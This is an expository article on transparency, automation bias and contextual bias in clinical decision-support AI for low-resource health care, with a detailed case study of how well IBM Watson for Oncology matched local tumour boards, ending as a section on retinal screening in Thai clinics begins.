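# Transparency and local trust in clinical decision-support AI in low-resource health care

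## How clinicians check advice from a machine

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a health worker patient-specific advice on diagnosis, referral or treatment. For example, a nurse might enter a child's temperature and breathing rate and get a suggested drug and dose. A technician might photograph the back of a diabetic patient's eye and get advice on whether to refer the patient. Health services in poorer regions are particularly interested in these tools because copying software costs far less than training specialists.

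A low-resource setting lacks the staff, tests, drugs, specialists or connectivity needed to provide care to the standard of a rich health system. Rich countries have such settings too, and *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* (Susanto, Lyell and colleagues, 2026) gives rural districts and Indigenous health services as examples. Many of the people who receive AI advice in these settings are not doctors. In Kenyan primary care, the clinician is often a clinical officer, who has no medical degree but is licensed to diagnose and prescribe.

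The systems come in three designs. A rule-based system follows instructions written by experts, such as "if a child coughs and breathes faster than a set rate, treat for pneumonia". To build a scoring model, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores fit past cases with known answers, such as X-rays that radiologists have labelled or the records of patients who later fell ill. The model then gives each new patient a probability or risk score, and the tool flags the patient if the score passes a threshold. A large language model is trained on large bodies of text and generates text. In a clinic, it can write comments on a clinician's notes. A system's training data are the cases, texts or expert judgments behind its behaviour.

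Written rules, scoring models and language models differ in how much a clinician can inspect. Anyone with the document can follow a written rule from the findings to the advice. A scoring model may contain millions of numbers and no readable text. A language model can give reasons in fluent prose when asked, but it generates them the same way it generates the advice, so they are not an independent record of how the advice was produced.

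### What a clinician can check advice against

A clinician who doubts a recommendation can compare it with what she already knows, order another test, ask a colleague, consult a guideline, find out how the tool has performed before, or study the tool's explanation. Susanto and colleagues write that clinicians in rich settings compare a system's output with additional tests and a subspecialist's opinion. In poorer settings, the data needed to confirm the output are often missing, so clinicians rely on experience and peers.

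Clinicians' own experience is an uneven check on a machine's advice. The World Health Organization (WHO) reports in *Africa’s health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026) that health workers in its African region correctly diagnose about 62% of cases and give appropriate treatment in 40% of those, so roughly one case in four gets both. A clinician working at that level will sometimes catch a machine's error and sometimes override correct advice. These low rates are also the best argument for trying the tools.

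As for colleagues, the GBD 2023 Human Resources for Health Collaborators (2026), in *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex*, estimated the health workforce of 204 countries and territories. They put the worldwide shortfall at 7.1 million doctors, measured against a moderate standard of health coverage. Their estimates for 2023, per 10,000 people, include these:

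| Place | Doctors | 95% uncertainty interval | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 36.5 | 34.1–39.4 | 121.8 |
| China | 31.7 | 23.7–41.7 | 50.5 |
| Thailand | 11.9 | 7.5–18.5 | 28.3 |
| Viet Nam | 11.6 | 7.0–18.4 | 22.0 |
| India | 10.5 | 6.1–18.0 | 10.8 |
| Rwanda | 9.5 | 6.7–13.1 | 11.9 |
| Pakistan | 8.4 | 5.1–12.6 | 7.2 |
| Bangladesh | 7.9 | 5.3–12.1 | 5.7 |
| Tanzania | 4.1 | 1.9–7.8 | 10.6 |
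| Kenya | 3.0 | 1.3–6.6 | 20.6 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2.9 | 2.2–4.5 | 14.5 |

The intervals are wide, and the doctor column understates how many people diagnose in Kenya because the collaborators count clinical officers separately. China's average is close to that of the rich countries, but it does not show how village clinics are staffed. A lack of training explains only part of the shortage of colleagues. WHO estimates that its African region has only 46% of the health workers it needs, while 943,000 trained health workers there were unemployed in 2024.

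*Radiologist workforce challenges and the burden of image interpretation in Ghana* (Ofori-Manteaw, Ofori and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.31 radiologists per 100,000 people in Ghana, against an average of 12 in the European Union. *Characteristics and Distribution of Radiologists in Saudi Arabia* (2025) gives a lower figure for Ghana, 0.17 per 100,000. Botswana is richer and has 0.64 per 100,000, but that is only 15 people, and *An audit of licenced radiological equipment and personnel in Botswana* (2024) found just four of them in the public sector. In Ghana, 53.8% of X-ray facilities have no radiologist on site. Ofori-Manteaw and colleagues interviewed eight frontline doctors there about what they do when an X-ray arrives without a report. The doctors said they relied on what they remembered from a short radiology course in medical school, and on senior colleagues when they could find one.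 One said that without knowledge "you resort to guesswork". Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, but they do show that a doctor in such a hospital who received an AI reading of a chest X-ray would have the image but no radiologist's report to compare it with.

To check an uncertain X-ray like that one, a rich hospital would order a scan or a laboratory culture. In poorer settings, Susanto and colleagues note that the available inputs may be clinical findings and basic laboratory tests, which are often data the tool has already used. A printed guideline is easier to obtain because it needs no specialist or electricity. However, it covers typical patients, and if its authors assumed tests or drugs that the clinic lacks, it has the same defect as the software.

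Clinicians can also check the tool itself rather than each piece of advice. In *Medical Malpractice and Black-Box Medicine*, the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price (2017) concluded that clinicians and hospitals are poorly placed to judge the accuracy of an algorithm whose reasoning they cannot inspect, but they can look into the developer's expertise and ask whether anyone independent has tested the algorithm. The most useful test is local validation, which measures a tool's performance with the patients, equipment and staff of the place where it will be used.

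Clinicians in most poor countries have little local evidence to look up when they check a machine's advice. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* (2026) cites a review of 7,314 clinical AI studies in which 71% of the datasets came from ten high-income countries, and 41% from the United States alone. According to *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (2026), 62.2% of the patient groups in tests of finished products came from high-income countries, 32.9% from upper-middle-income countries, 4.9% from lower-middle-income countries and none from low-income ones. Susanto and colleagues cite a review of a different set of studies, in which every evaluation in a clinical setting took place in a high-income country. Low- and middle-income countries are better represented in eye imaging. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) found that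 they supplied a quarter of the 192 datasets used to validate commercial eye-image tools, though most of those came from China and India.

The last check is the tool's explanation of why it gave a particular output for a particular patient. This differs from transparency, which is the disclosure of what a tool is, what its makers built it on, how they tested it and where it fails. Susanto and colleagues argue that explanation becomes critical where confirming data are limited, because clinicians have little else to examine. This is reasonable, but a list of the risk factors behind a score adds no new fact about the patient, and a clinician needs her own knowledge to see that the list is wrong. The studies they cite in support found that when clinicians could understand the results, acceptance was higher and perceptions were more positive, but higher acceptance is a benefit only if the advice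 is right.

### Two opposite failures

Appropriate reliance means accepting the software's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice both harm patients, and a measure that reduces one error can increase the other. For example, a stern warning about the software's mistakes will lead clinicians to reject more of its good advice as well as more of its bad advice.

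How often clinicians follow a tool's advice does not show whether they rely on it appropriately. Suppose a system is right in 80 cases out of 100. One clinician accepts those 80 recommendations and rejects the 20 wrong ones. Another accepts 60 of the right recommendations and all 20 wrong ones, and rejects the other 20 right ones. Both follow the advice 80 times, but the first makes no mistakes and the second makes 40. Had the second clinician accepted every recommendation, she would have made 20.

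Trust is a readiness to accept advice without checking it each time. Clinicians may accept wrong advice if they trust too much, or reject correct advice if they trust too little. Tun, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, divide trust into belief that what someone claims is true, confidence that they will keep their commitments, and faith in their competence. They add that trust is valuable only when the person or thing trusted is reliable. Their review of 27 studies found eight influences on health workers' trust, including transparency, training, ease of use, clinical reliability and the freedom to overrule the system. Most of the studies used interviews or other qualitative methods, and 19 came from the United States or continental Europe. They are good evidence of what makes American or European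 clinicians more willing to use a tool, but much weaker evidence of whether those clinicians accept the right recommendations, or of what would make a clinical officer working alone more willing to use one.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other available evidence should lead a person to reject it. Price (2019), in *Medical AI and Contextual Bias*, distinguishes errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, where a person overlooks a problem because the software didn't flag it. Researchers had already observed both kinds of error with decision support for prescribing and for reading mammograms and heart tracings. Later experiments on physicians have measured automation bias with newer systems.

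Automation bias means following a machine's advice against other available evidence, and a poor clinic may have no such evidence. A doctor shows this bias if she has a normal laboratory result and still follows a program that calls the patient septic. If she has no laboratory and follows the same program, she makes the same error, but she had nothing to check the advice against. Training her to be more sceptical could help in the first case, but in the second it would only change which patients she gets wrong. There she needs a test, a colleague or a better tool.

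Price gives four reasons, from weakest to strongest, not to rely on a human to correct the machine. Clinicians often do not know the best option themselves, and may overrule correct advice because of a mistaken intuition. Those who do know may defer to the software anyway. Their knowledge may fade as the software takes over the tasks that maintained it. And in many places no one with the right skills is present, which is why the software was brought in. Price still thinks some willingness to defer is desirable, because patients lose the benefit of a good system if clinicians constantly second-guess it.

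### Data from somewhere else

Price mainly explains why advice that was right in one place might be wrong in another. Developers in the United States tend to train medical AI on data from leading hospitals, which keep the best records and can afford the legal work that research on patient data requires. These hospitals' names also help to sell the product, and developers expect that training on the work of eminent doctors will make it easier to satisfy regulators, courts and insurers. Price calls the resulting problem contextual bias. It arises when the AI is moved to a different setting, so it can occur even if the original hospital practised good medicine without prejudice. Price and Cohen (2024), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, later described it more generally as performance that varies substantially from place to place.

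A model's new patients may differ from those it learned from. Clopidogrel, a drug that prevents heart attacks and strokes, works less well in people who carry a particular variant of one gene. According to figures Price cites, 10–20% of people of European ancestry carry the variant, compared with 23–45% of East Asians and 40–77% of Pacific Islanders, yet 95% of the participants in the first clinical studies were of European descent. A model that learned from those participants would recommend the drug too often in Hawaii. Places also differ in how common a disease is and how severe it has become by the time people seek care. Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for any such difference between the cases a model was built on and those it is now used on.

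Drugs, tests, skills and costs also differ between hospitals, and Price separates diagnosis from treatment. Whether a patient has bleeding around the brain does not depend on the hospital, but the best treatment may. In his example, a surgeon starts a routine removal of an inflamed gallbladder and finds signs of cancer. If the surgeon has the right skill and instruments, removing the cancer immediately gives the patient the best chance. Otherwise, the surgeon may tear the gallbladder and spread the cancer through the abdomen, so it is safer to stop and refer the patient. Software that had learned only from expert surgeons could well recommend continuing. Price considers this kind of error worse than recommending a machine the hospital does not own, because a missing machine is obvious. Repeated advice to order scans may also lead a small hospital to buy a scanner when a cheaper approach would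 have suited it better.

Places also differ in how people measure and record findings. Price mentions an algorithm developed in Washington state to find lung cancer patients likely to respond to targeted drugs. It worked well there but quite poorly in Kentucky, partly because the health records used different language. Between countries, even more may change at once, including the camera, the laboratory's units, the language of the notes and whether clinicians write down normal findings, while the patient's illness stays the same.

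Price argues that a bare recommendation gives a doctor no way to tell whether it rests on the patient's condition or on the resources of a distant hospital. He accepts much of the objection that all medicine is developed in some settings and used in others, since drug trials enrol only some populations and doctors in village clinics also trained in teaching hospitals. But a doctor, he replies, adapts to her surroundings and can see why a textbook recommends one treatment. He also rejects the hope that the software will improve through use. It can do so only if somebody collects the results and returns them to the developer, and the clinics where it performs worst are the least likely to have the equipment for that.

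Price was making a prediction in 2019, and he wrote that he could not yet point to instances of the harm he described. Most of his evidence came from American medicine before AI. He expected the problem to affect skin images a lot and retinal images perhaps hardly at all. He also warned against holding tools back until they are perfect, since an imperfect one may still improve on the care patients now receive.

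### The same tool at two disease frequencies

One part of this needs no field study, because arithmetic settles it. A tool's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it flags. Its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it leaves unflagged. Developers usually report these two figures. A clinician with a flagged patient in front of her needs a different one, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the disease. It depends on prevalence, the share of all the people tested who have the disease:

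positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Take a tool with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and use it on 1,000 people in each of two places.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| Flagged, with the disease | 90 | 9 |
| Flagged, without the disease | 90 | 99 |
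| Positive predictive value | 50% | about 8% |

If a tool correctly identifies 90% of patients who have a disease and 90% of those who don't, the reliability of a positive result still depends on how common the disease is. Where 10% of the patients tested have the disease, a positive result is right half the time. Where 1% have it, a positive result is right about one time in twelve, even though the software and both accuracy figures are the same. This is because there are so many more healthy patients that false positives far outnumber true positives. In a specialist hospital where half the patients tested have the disease, 90% of positive results would be right, and a developer who had seen the tool used only there would have good reason to be pleased with it.

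Suppose that, in the same example, a second test that is equally accurate and has independent errors confirms a positive result. The chance of disease rises from 50% to 90% at 10% prevalence, and from about 8% to 45% at 1% prevalence. A clinic without the second test has to act on the lower probability in each case.

A clinician cannot tell from a single case which of these situations she is in, because the flag looks the same at either prevalence. Predictive value describes a group, so to estimate it someone has to follow up flagged patients and count how many had the disease. A clinician who sees 20 people a day at 1% prevalence would get about two flags a day. Over 50 working days, nine of roughly 100 flags would be correct, and the tool would miss one sick patient. If flagged patients leave for a distant hospital and no report comes back, she never learns which flags were correct. If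 reports do come back, she sees mostly false alarms and may start to ignore the flags, including the correct ones.

Assuming that sensitivity and specificity stay at 90% is optimistic, because both can fall when the patients or the equipment change. A developer can move the threshold or recalibrate the scores to match how common the disease is in the new place, but either step requires local patients whose true diagnosis is known. Measuring sensitivity also requires testing people the tool did not flag, and few clinics that are short of tests will use them on patients who seem well.

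## Watson for Oncology and the export of one hospital's treatment preferences

Watson for Oncology was a clinical decision-support system that recommended cancer treatments. IBM began selling it in the mid-2010s. By 2017 more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use it, and it had more customers in India and Southeast Asia than in the United States. Its recommendations came from doctors at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, which makes it a practical case of the contextual bias that Price described. Most of the hospitals that tested it were well-equipped cancer centres rather than low-resource settings, and they had specialists who could say where the advice did not fit their patients.

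### Where the recommendations came from

A doctor or nurse entered the patient's details, such as age, type and stage of cancer, test results and earlier treatment. The system then marked each possible treatment green (recommended), orange (worth considering) or red (not recommended). It displayed medical articles beside the treatments, so a user could easily assume that the program had derived its ratings from them.

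The medical news outlet STAT investigated Watson for Oncology in 2017. Its report, republished by Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering decided which facts about a patient mattered and which treatment such a patient should get. The program searched the literature separately for reading that supported the recommendation. The doctors also trained it on real cases from their hospital, but from these it learned which treatments they preferred, not which patients had lived longer.

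STAT's reporters sat in on a bladder cancer training session, where three cancer doctors had to decide what the system should recommend when the cancer had survived six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. Another option was more chemotherapy combined with radiation. The radiation specialist said that they did not have a randomised trial to support every decision, and that it was hard to know whether a treatment belonged in green without evidence. They had to choose a colour anyway. A doctor in another country would later see that colour without hearing the discussion, and could not tell from it whether a green recommendation rested on several large trials or on three people's judgment.

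IBM wrote on its blog that doctors received ranked options "along with the rationale and supporting evidence". Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, said that Watson recommended a taxane, a chemotherapy drug, for some patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. He normally used taxanes only when the cancer had spread there, and the supporting article showed that the drug worked in such patients. Kang could see that the evidence concerned different patients, but he could not find out why the system had recommended the drug for his. A less specialised doctor might have mistaken the article for the explanation.

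Some users misunderstood where the advice came from. A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told patients that Watson was like "a worldwide consultation". The head of a New Jersey hospital group believed Watson's database recorded how clinicians around the world treated colon cancer and what had worked best. The head of IBM's health division, Deborah DiSanzo, told STAT that the sheer amount of data removed any bias. IBM later said she had been talking about Watson in general, a brand that covered many products.

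The trainers in New York were more candid. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, said that they did not hesitate to put their bias, "a very unapologetic bias", into the system, because it rested on vast experience, which he considered the next best thing to randomised trials. He said that they followed the evidence where it existed, and that doctors who had not seen thousands of patients with a rare cancer should be able to draw on the experience of those who had. This is a good argument for sharing expert opinion, as textbooks do, because somebody has to choose a treatment when no trial exists. But it depends on the recipient knowing whose opinion it is. A doctor who mistakes one New York hospital's advice for a worldwide consensus has no reason to ask whether her patients resemble that hospital's patients.

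### Agreement by country and cancer

Hospitals usually tested Watson by measuring concordance, the share of cases in which its advice matched local clinicians' decisions. Those decisions often came from a tumour board, a group of specialists who discuss each patient together. Researchers used a strict count of agreement, which required the local treatment to be green, and a loose count, which also allowed orange.

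The reported agreement rate depends heavily on which count is used. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine studies from China, South Korea and India. Local teams and Watson agreed in 81.5% of 1,807 cases under the loose count, but in 52.7% of 2,463 cases under the strict count. A company could therefore truthfully advertise about 80% agreement when the system's first choice matched the doctors' choice in only about half of cases.

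The fullest collection of results is by Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, who found 26 studies of Watson. These are some of the results they list:

| Country | Cancer | Cases | Green only | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Breast | 638 | 62% | 93% |
| United States | Breast | 88 | 78.5% | 87.9% |
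| Thailand | Rectal | 29 | not given | 86.2% |
| Thailand | Breast | 126 | not given | 59.5% |
| South Korea | Stomach | 65 | 41.5% | 87.7% |
| South Korea | Colorectal | 656 | 48.9% | 65.8% |
| South Korea | Breast | 95 | not given | 23.2% |
| China | Ovarian | 24 | not given | 95.8% |
| China | Breast | 1,301 | 25.1% | 69.4% |
| China | Breast, metastatic | 102 | 17.7% | 27.5% |
| China | Stomach | 42 | not given | 11.9% |

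Wu and colleagues give the full range as 23.2% to 95.8%, but their table includes a figure of 11.9% for stomach cancer in China. Both extremes come from very small groups, with the highest representing 23 of 24 patients and the lowest five of 42.

Agreement with Watson was also low for stomach cancer in an early Korean study. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the Korean study covered 525 patients and found agreement of 49% for stomach cancer and 73% for colon cancer.

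IBM's supporters quoted the Indian result most. The oncology news site ecancer reported from a 2016 conference that Watson's green or orange advice matched the tumour board's at Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru in 90% of breast cancer cases (the later journal article gave 93%). It also reported agreement of nearly 80% when the cancer had not spread to other organs and 45% when it had. The overall rate cannot be higher than the rates for both groups, so the two lower figures presumably use the strict count.

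The best-known failure was at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, where oncologists tried the system in 2017, found that it agreed with them in about 33% of cases and decided not to buy it. They never published the trial, but *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system* (Tupasela and Di Nucci, 2020) gives details from interviews. The hospital used 31 virtual patients. One doctor said that the advice was seriously flawed for a third of them, acceptable but not quite what the doctors would have chosen for another third, and in full agreement for the rest. The 33% therefore counts only full agreement, and including acceptable advice might have raised it to about two thirds. The result is still poor, but it is not directly comparable with India's 90% because the two hospitals measured agreement differently.

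### Why local doctors disagreed

*Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) compared Watson's recommendations for 65 stomach cancer patients with the choices of the tumour board at Gachon Gil Medical Center in Incheon, Korea, and explained the disagreements case by case. In 38 patients, the board did not choose Watson's green (recommended) option. In half of those 38, the board wanted to give the drug S-1 on its own after surgery, while Watson recommended other drugs or chemotherapy with radiation. Doctors use S-1 routinely in Korea but not in the United States. Three patients refused an expensive drug that the national insurance did not cover, and three wanted to join a clinical trial. Most of the other disagreements were about which chemotherapy to give once the cancer had spread.

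Korean specialists see far more stomach cancer than their New York counterparts, and they had good grounds for keeping to S-1 rather than adopting the New York hospital's preferred treatment. Korea has more than 4% of the world's new cases, and Choi and colleagues note that its patients survive longer than those in Western countries. Survival also depends on how early doctors find the tumour, so this difference does not prove that S-1 is the better treatment.

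Watson and Chinese doctors sometimes disagreed because China and the United States had approved different drugs. Yao and colleagues compared Watson's advice with the treatment that 165 patients with advanced lung cancer had received at a Beijing hospital, and found agreement in 73.3% of cases. In 28 of the 44 disagreements, the doctors had used icotinib or nedaplatin, which Chinese regulators had approved and American regulators had not. When the researchers counted each as equivalent to a similar drug among Watson's options, agreement rose to 90.3%. In the Chinese study of metastatic breast cancer, where agreement was only 27.5%, about 40% of the disagreements arose because Watson recommended a class of drugs that China had not yet approved.

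Timing also reduced agreement between Watson and local doctors. Yao and colleagues ran a 2019 version of the software on 165 patients treated between 2014 and 2018. Only five had received a treatment it rated green, partly because it now recommended immunotherapy drugs that had not been available in China. In Korea, the software fell behind local practice. Wu and colleagues describe a study of colorectal cancer in which agreement for metastatic disease fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after the national insurance began to pay for newer biologic drugs. Doctors switched to the new drugs, while Watson still recommended the older ones. Mark Kris, the lead trainer at Memorial Sloan Kettering, admitted to STAT that updating the system was a struggle. He said that the guidelines for one kind of lung cancer had recently changed within a week, and that the system could not be updated that fast.

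Age was another common reason for disagreement. In the Indian study, patients aged 75 or over were much less likely to receive a treatment that Watson rated as acceptable. Wu and colleagues explain that doctors often treat old or frail patients less aggressively than guidelines advise, because they weigh other illnesses and what the patient can tolerate. One Chinese study found lower agreement for lung cancer patients whose tumours had not been tested for a particular gene mutation. Another found lower agreement for women with cervical cancer from rural areas, which may reflect poorer access to radiotherapy and newer drugs. One would expect these differences to be largest in low-resource settings.

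The Danish doctors told Tupasela and Di Nucci that Watson gave too much weight to American studies, including some that European doctors disregard. They had more trust in research from the cancer registries of Denmark and its neighbours, which cover the whole population. Watson displayed links to studies but did not show how much weight it gave each one, so a user could read every linked article and still not see the preference for American studies.

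A system may also rank two available treatments in another hospital's order, which is harder to notice than a missing drug. Kim, Woo and colleagues (2019) found this in *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*. They compared the choices of a Korean tumour board and Watson with the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centres. The board's choices complied with the guidelines in 97% of 69 cases and Watson's in about nine out of ten, but the board's choice matched Watson's green (recommended) choice in only 46.4% of cases. The guidelines allow several treatments for many patients, and Watson's order of preference among them came from training in New York and a scoring method that IBM kept confidential.

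IBM said that hospitals could adapt the system to local practice, and some did. At Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, oncologists follow Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer, and the hospital added local treatments to Watson. Nan Chen, who managed the programme there, told STAT that his doctors then saw little point in having a computer repeat what they had just taught it. This is an awkward problem for any such product, because the hospitals with enough expertise to adapt its advice need that advice least.

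### Agreement as evidence

According to Tupasela and Di Nucci, IBM's website told hospitals that Watson "agrees" with physicians in the vast majority of cases. Andrew Norden, then the deputy health chief of IBM's Watson Health division, was at first more careful about the Indian study. He said in Fierce Biotech's report that the researchers had not designed the study to show whether the machine or the doctors were right, but then said that the 90% figure validated the system as useful.

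High concordance with a tumour board does not show that Watson improves treatment. If its recommendations always matched the board's, Watson could save the board time but could not improve a single treatment. It can improve treatment only when its recommendation differs from the doctors' and is right. A high concordance figure shows that the system rarely proposes something the local doctors would find strange, which is useful to know before a hospital buys it. The figure does not reveal cases in which the doctors and the software make the same mistake.

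A low figure is just as hard to interpret, because either Watson or the doctors could be wrong. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, tried to find out which. They took 313 pairs of treatments from Bumrungrad, each made up of the treatment a patient had received and the one Watson recommended. Where the two differed, a panel of the hospital's experienced oncologists judged them without knowing which was Watson's.

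| Panel's judgment | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Identical treatments, not reviewed | 166 |
| Different but equally acceptable | 21 |
| Both acceptable, Watson's preferred | 18 |
| Both acceptable, hospital's preferred | 14 |
| Only Watson's acceptable | 19 |
| Only the hospital's acceptable | 47 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

Among the 147 pairs that differed, the panel favoured the hospital's treatment in 61 and Watson's in 37. In the other 49 it found them equally good or rejected both. In one case the panel thought that a 70-year-old with advanced lung cancer should have had chemotherapy, as Watson recommended, but the hospital had given only radiation to relieve symptoms. In another, it judged Watson's chemotherapy too toxic for a 75-year-old. For one patient with rectal cancer, Watson and the hospital proposed very similar treatments, and the panel rejected both as out of date. If the two treatments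 had been identical, the study would have recorded them as agreement and the panel would not have reviewed them.

This design is much better than simply counting agreement, but the panel's definition of "acceptable" as consistent with Bumrungrad's own practice favoured the hospital. The researchers also excluded cases where Watson recommended a treatment that was not available in Thailand, which favoured Watson. Some of the researchers worked for IBM, and the hospital was an IBM customer.

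The other studies have similar weaknesses. STAT found in 2017 that paying customers or IBM staff had taken part in all but one study of the product. Tupasela and Di Nucci cite a critic of the Indian study who pointed out that it excluded many patients and that the researchers recalculated agreement after letting the oncologists change their preferred treatments. Wu and colleagues suspect that studies with poor results were less likely to appear in journals, and the Danish study is an example.

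A few researchers also compared survival. In a Chinese study of 235 stomach cancer patients, those whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived for an average of 30.0 months and the others for 16.4 months. The difference may not be due to the advice, because doctors depart from standard treatment most often when a patient is frail or has other illnesses, and such patients die sooner whatever treatment they get. Patients who could not afford the recommended drug may also have been worse off in other ways. Wu and colleagues advise caution for similar reasons.

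A randomised trial could have dealt with that problem by assigning the system to doctors or patients by lot, but IBM did not run one before selling it. Norden told STAT that nobody had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes either, because their value is obvious. The comparison is poor because a person without a parachute almost certainly dies, whereas a patient without Watson still gets a treatment chosen by a doctor, and at Bumrungrad the doctor's choice was more often the better of the two. The comparison would be fairer for a hospital with no cancer specialists, but nobody ran a trial at such a hospital either.

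### Who changed their minds

McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues (2019), in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, studied how Watson's advice affected doctors with different amounts of expertise. They used the records of 88 women with breast cancer from a cancer centre in Hackensack, New Jersey. Thirteen of the centre's oncologists took part, of whom three specialised in breast cancer, four in other solid tumours and six in blood cancers. Each doctor read a selection of cases and chose a treatment for each, then saw Watson's options and chose again. The screen also showed data from a company called Cota on how other American hospitals had treated similar patients and how long those patients had survived.

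The breast specialists changed their decision in 6.4% of cases. The other doctors changed theirs in about 39%.

| | Breast specialists | Other oncologists |
|---|---|---|
| Case readings | 78 | 339 |
| Chose green or orange before the advice | 89.7% | 75.5% |
| Chose green or orange after the advice | 88.5% | 95.3% |
| Chose red after the advice | 11.5% | 4.7% |

McNamara and colleagues conclude that the system improved the decisions of doctors who were not breast specialists. This is plausible because a doctor who mainly treats leukaemia will not know every recent change in breast cancer treatment. Breast specialists working without the system chose a green or orange treatment in almost 88% of their readings, so a doctor who switched from red to green usually moved closer to what a specialist would have done. Generalists in poorly staffed hospitals need this kind of help.

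The same numbers could also mean that the other oncologists deferred to Watson too readily. After seeing its advice, they chose treatments it had marked red less than half as often as the breast specialists did. The specialists knew enough to keep rejecting the advice in some cases, while the others may have accepted it in similar cases because they had no grounds for an objection. McNamara and colleagues judged every decision by Watson's own colours, so they counted it as an improvement when a doctor gave up a sound treatment that Watson had marked red.

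Those colours were open to dispute even in the United States. For 17 of the 88 women, Watson marked red the treatment that American hospitals most often gave to similar patients. McNamara and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors need decision support, but it could equally mean that many American oncologists did not share Memorial Sloan Kettering's preferences. One of the three breast specialists had worked there, and she chose green treatments in 84% of cases, compared with 75% for her colleagues. With so few doctors, that difference could be due to chance. The Hackensack oncologists had also noticed in early testing that Watson's options for older women were more aggressive than their own, much as doctors in Asia had.

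The experiment had no comparison group of doctors who reviewed the cases again without advice, and some doctors would probably have changed their minds anyway. It also cannot separate the effect of Watson from that of Cota's survival data. IBM and Cota both had employees among the researchers, and Norden was a co-author. Each reading is probably true of some decisions, but the experiment cannot show how many, because nobody independently judged which of Watson's recommendations were right, and the researchers did not include any they knew to be wrong.

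### A hospital with no cancer specialists

STAT's investigation covered UB Songdo Hospital, in the capital of Mongolia, which employed no oncologists. Generalists with little or no cancer training treated its patients, and according to Scientific American they followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. The source for this was Nan Chen of Bumrungrad, whose company owned most of the hospital. He called the system incredibly beneficial there and said this was the kind of thing IBM dreamed about.

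He may have been right about the benefit. A generalist choosing chemotherapy without help could easily do worse than by following a leading cancer centre's preferences, even if those preferences fit poorly. The Danish doctors who turned Watson down also thought it might help hospitals with less expertise than theirs. But the near-perfect acceptance rate is not evidence of a benefit, because generalists who could not tell good advice from bad would have followed both. Tupasela and Di Nucci similarly argue that inexperienced oncologists may not know enough to examine the evidence Watson offers them.

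Measuring concordance would not have helped either, because the Mongolian hospital had no specialists whose decisions could be compared with Watson's. Checking the advice would have meant sending a sample of cases to outside oncologists who knew which drugs, tests and follow-up care were available in Mongolia, or recording what happened to the patients. Chen was describing the version that Bumrungrad had modified, so the Mongolian doctors were receiving the New York hospital's treatment preferences with some of the Bangkok hospital's added. STAT reported no local validation or patient outcomes from Mongolia.

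### What became of the product

Watson was expensive for a poor hospital. In 2017 IBM charged between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many of its products the hospital bought. Linking the system to electronic records cost extra, and without that link someone had to type in each patient's details. Watson still spread in China. Yao and colleagues reported in 2020 that more than 70 medical institutions there had used it for over 10,000 patients.

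IBM gave up most of its health business two years later. TechRadar's *IBM is retiring its Watson IoT cloud management platform* dates the sale of Watson Health to January 2022. The buyer, the investment firm Francisco Partners, named the new company Merative. The list of assets in Citeline's *IBM Divests Watson Health Assets To Focus On Cloud And AI Businesses* includes Micromedex, MarketScan and Clinical Development, but not Watson for Oncology.

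Researchers have since turned to large language models, which they still mostly test by measuring agreement with a tumour board. Wu and colleagues found 15 such studies, mainly of versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI has since replaced. Agreement ranged from 16% in a study of ten breast cancer cases to 93% in a study of 171 prostate cancer cases. All 15 took place in Germany, Switzerland, Spain, South Korea or the United States.

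## Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic damage to the retina looks the same at any hospital, whereas the best cancer treatment varies between hospitals, so software that recognises retinal damage in one country has a better chance of working in another. Google built such a system and began testing it in Thai clinics in 2018. It graded readable photographs about as well as local specialists did, but nurses in ordinary clinics took many photographs that it could not grade.

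Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors grade it as mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In the proliferative stage, fragile new vessels have started to grow. Fluid can also collect at the centre of the retina (macular oedema). Brant, Singh and colleagues note in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) that half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years, and that laser treatment and modern drugs make blindness much less likely.

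A nurse photographs the patient's retina with a special camera. The software grades the photograph and advises whether to refer the patient to an eye doctor. Google's system, as used in Indian clinics, advises referral for moderate or worse retinopathy, for macular oedema, and for any eye it cannot grade.

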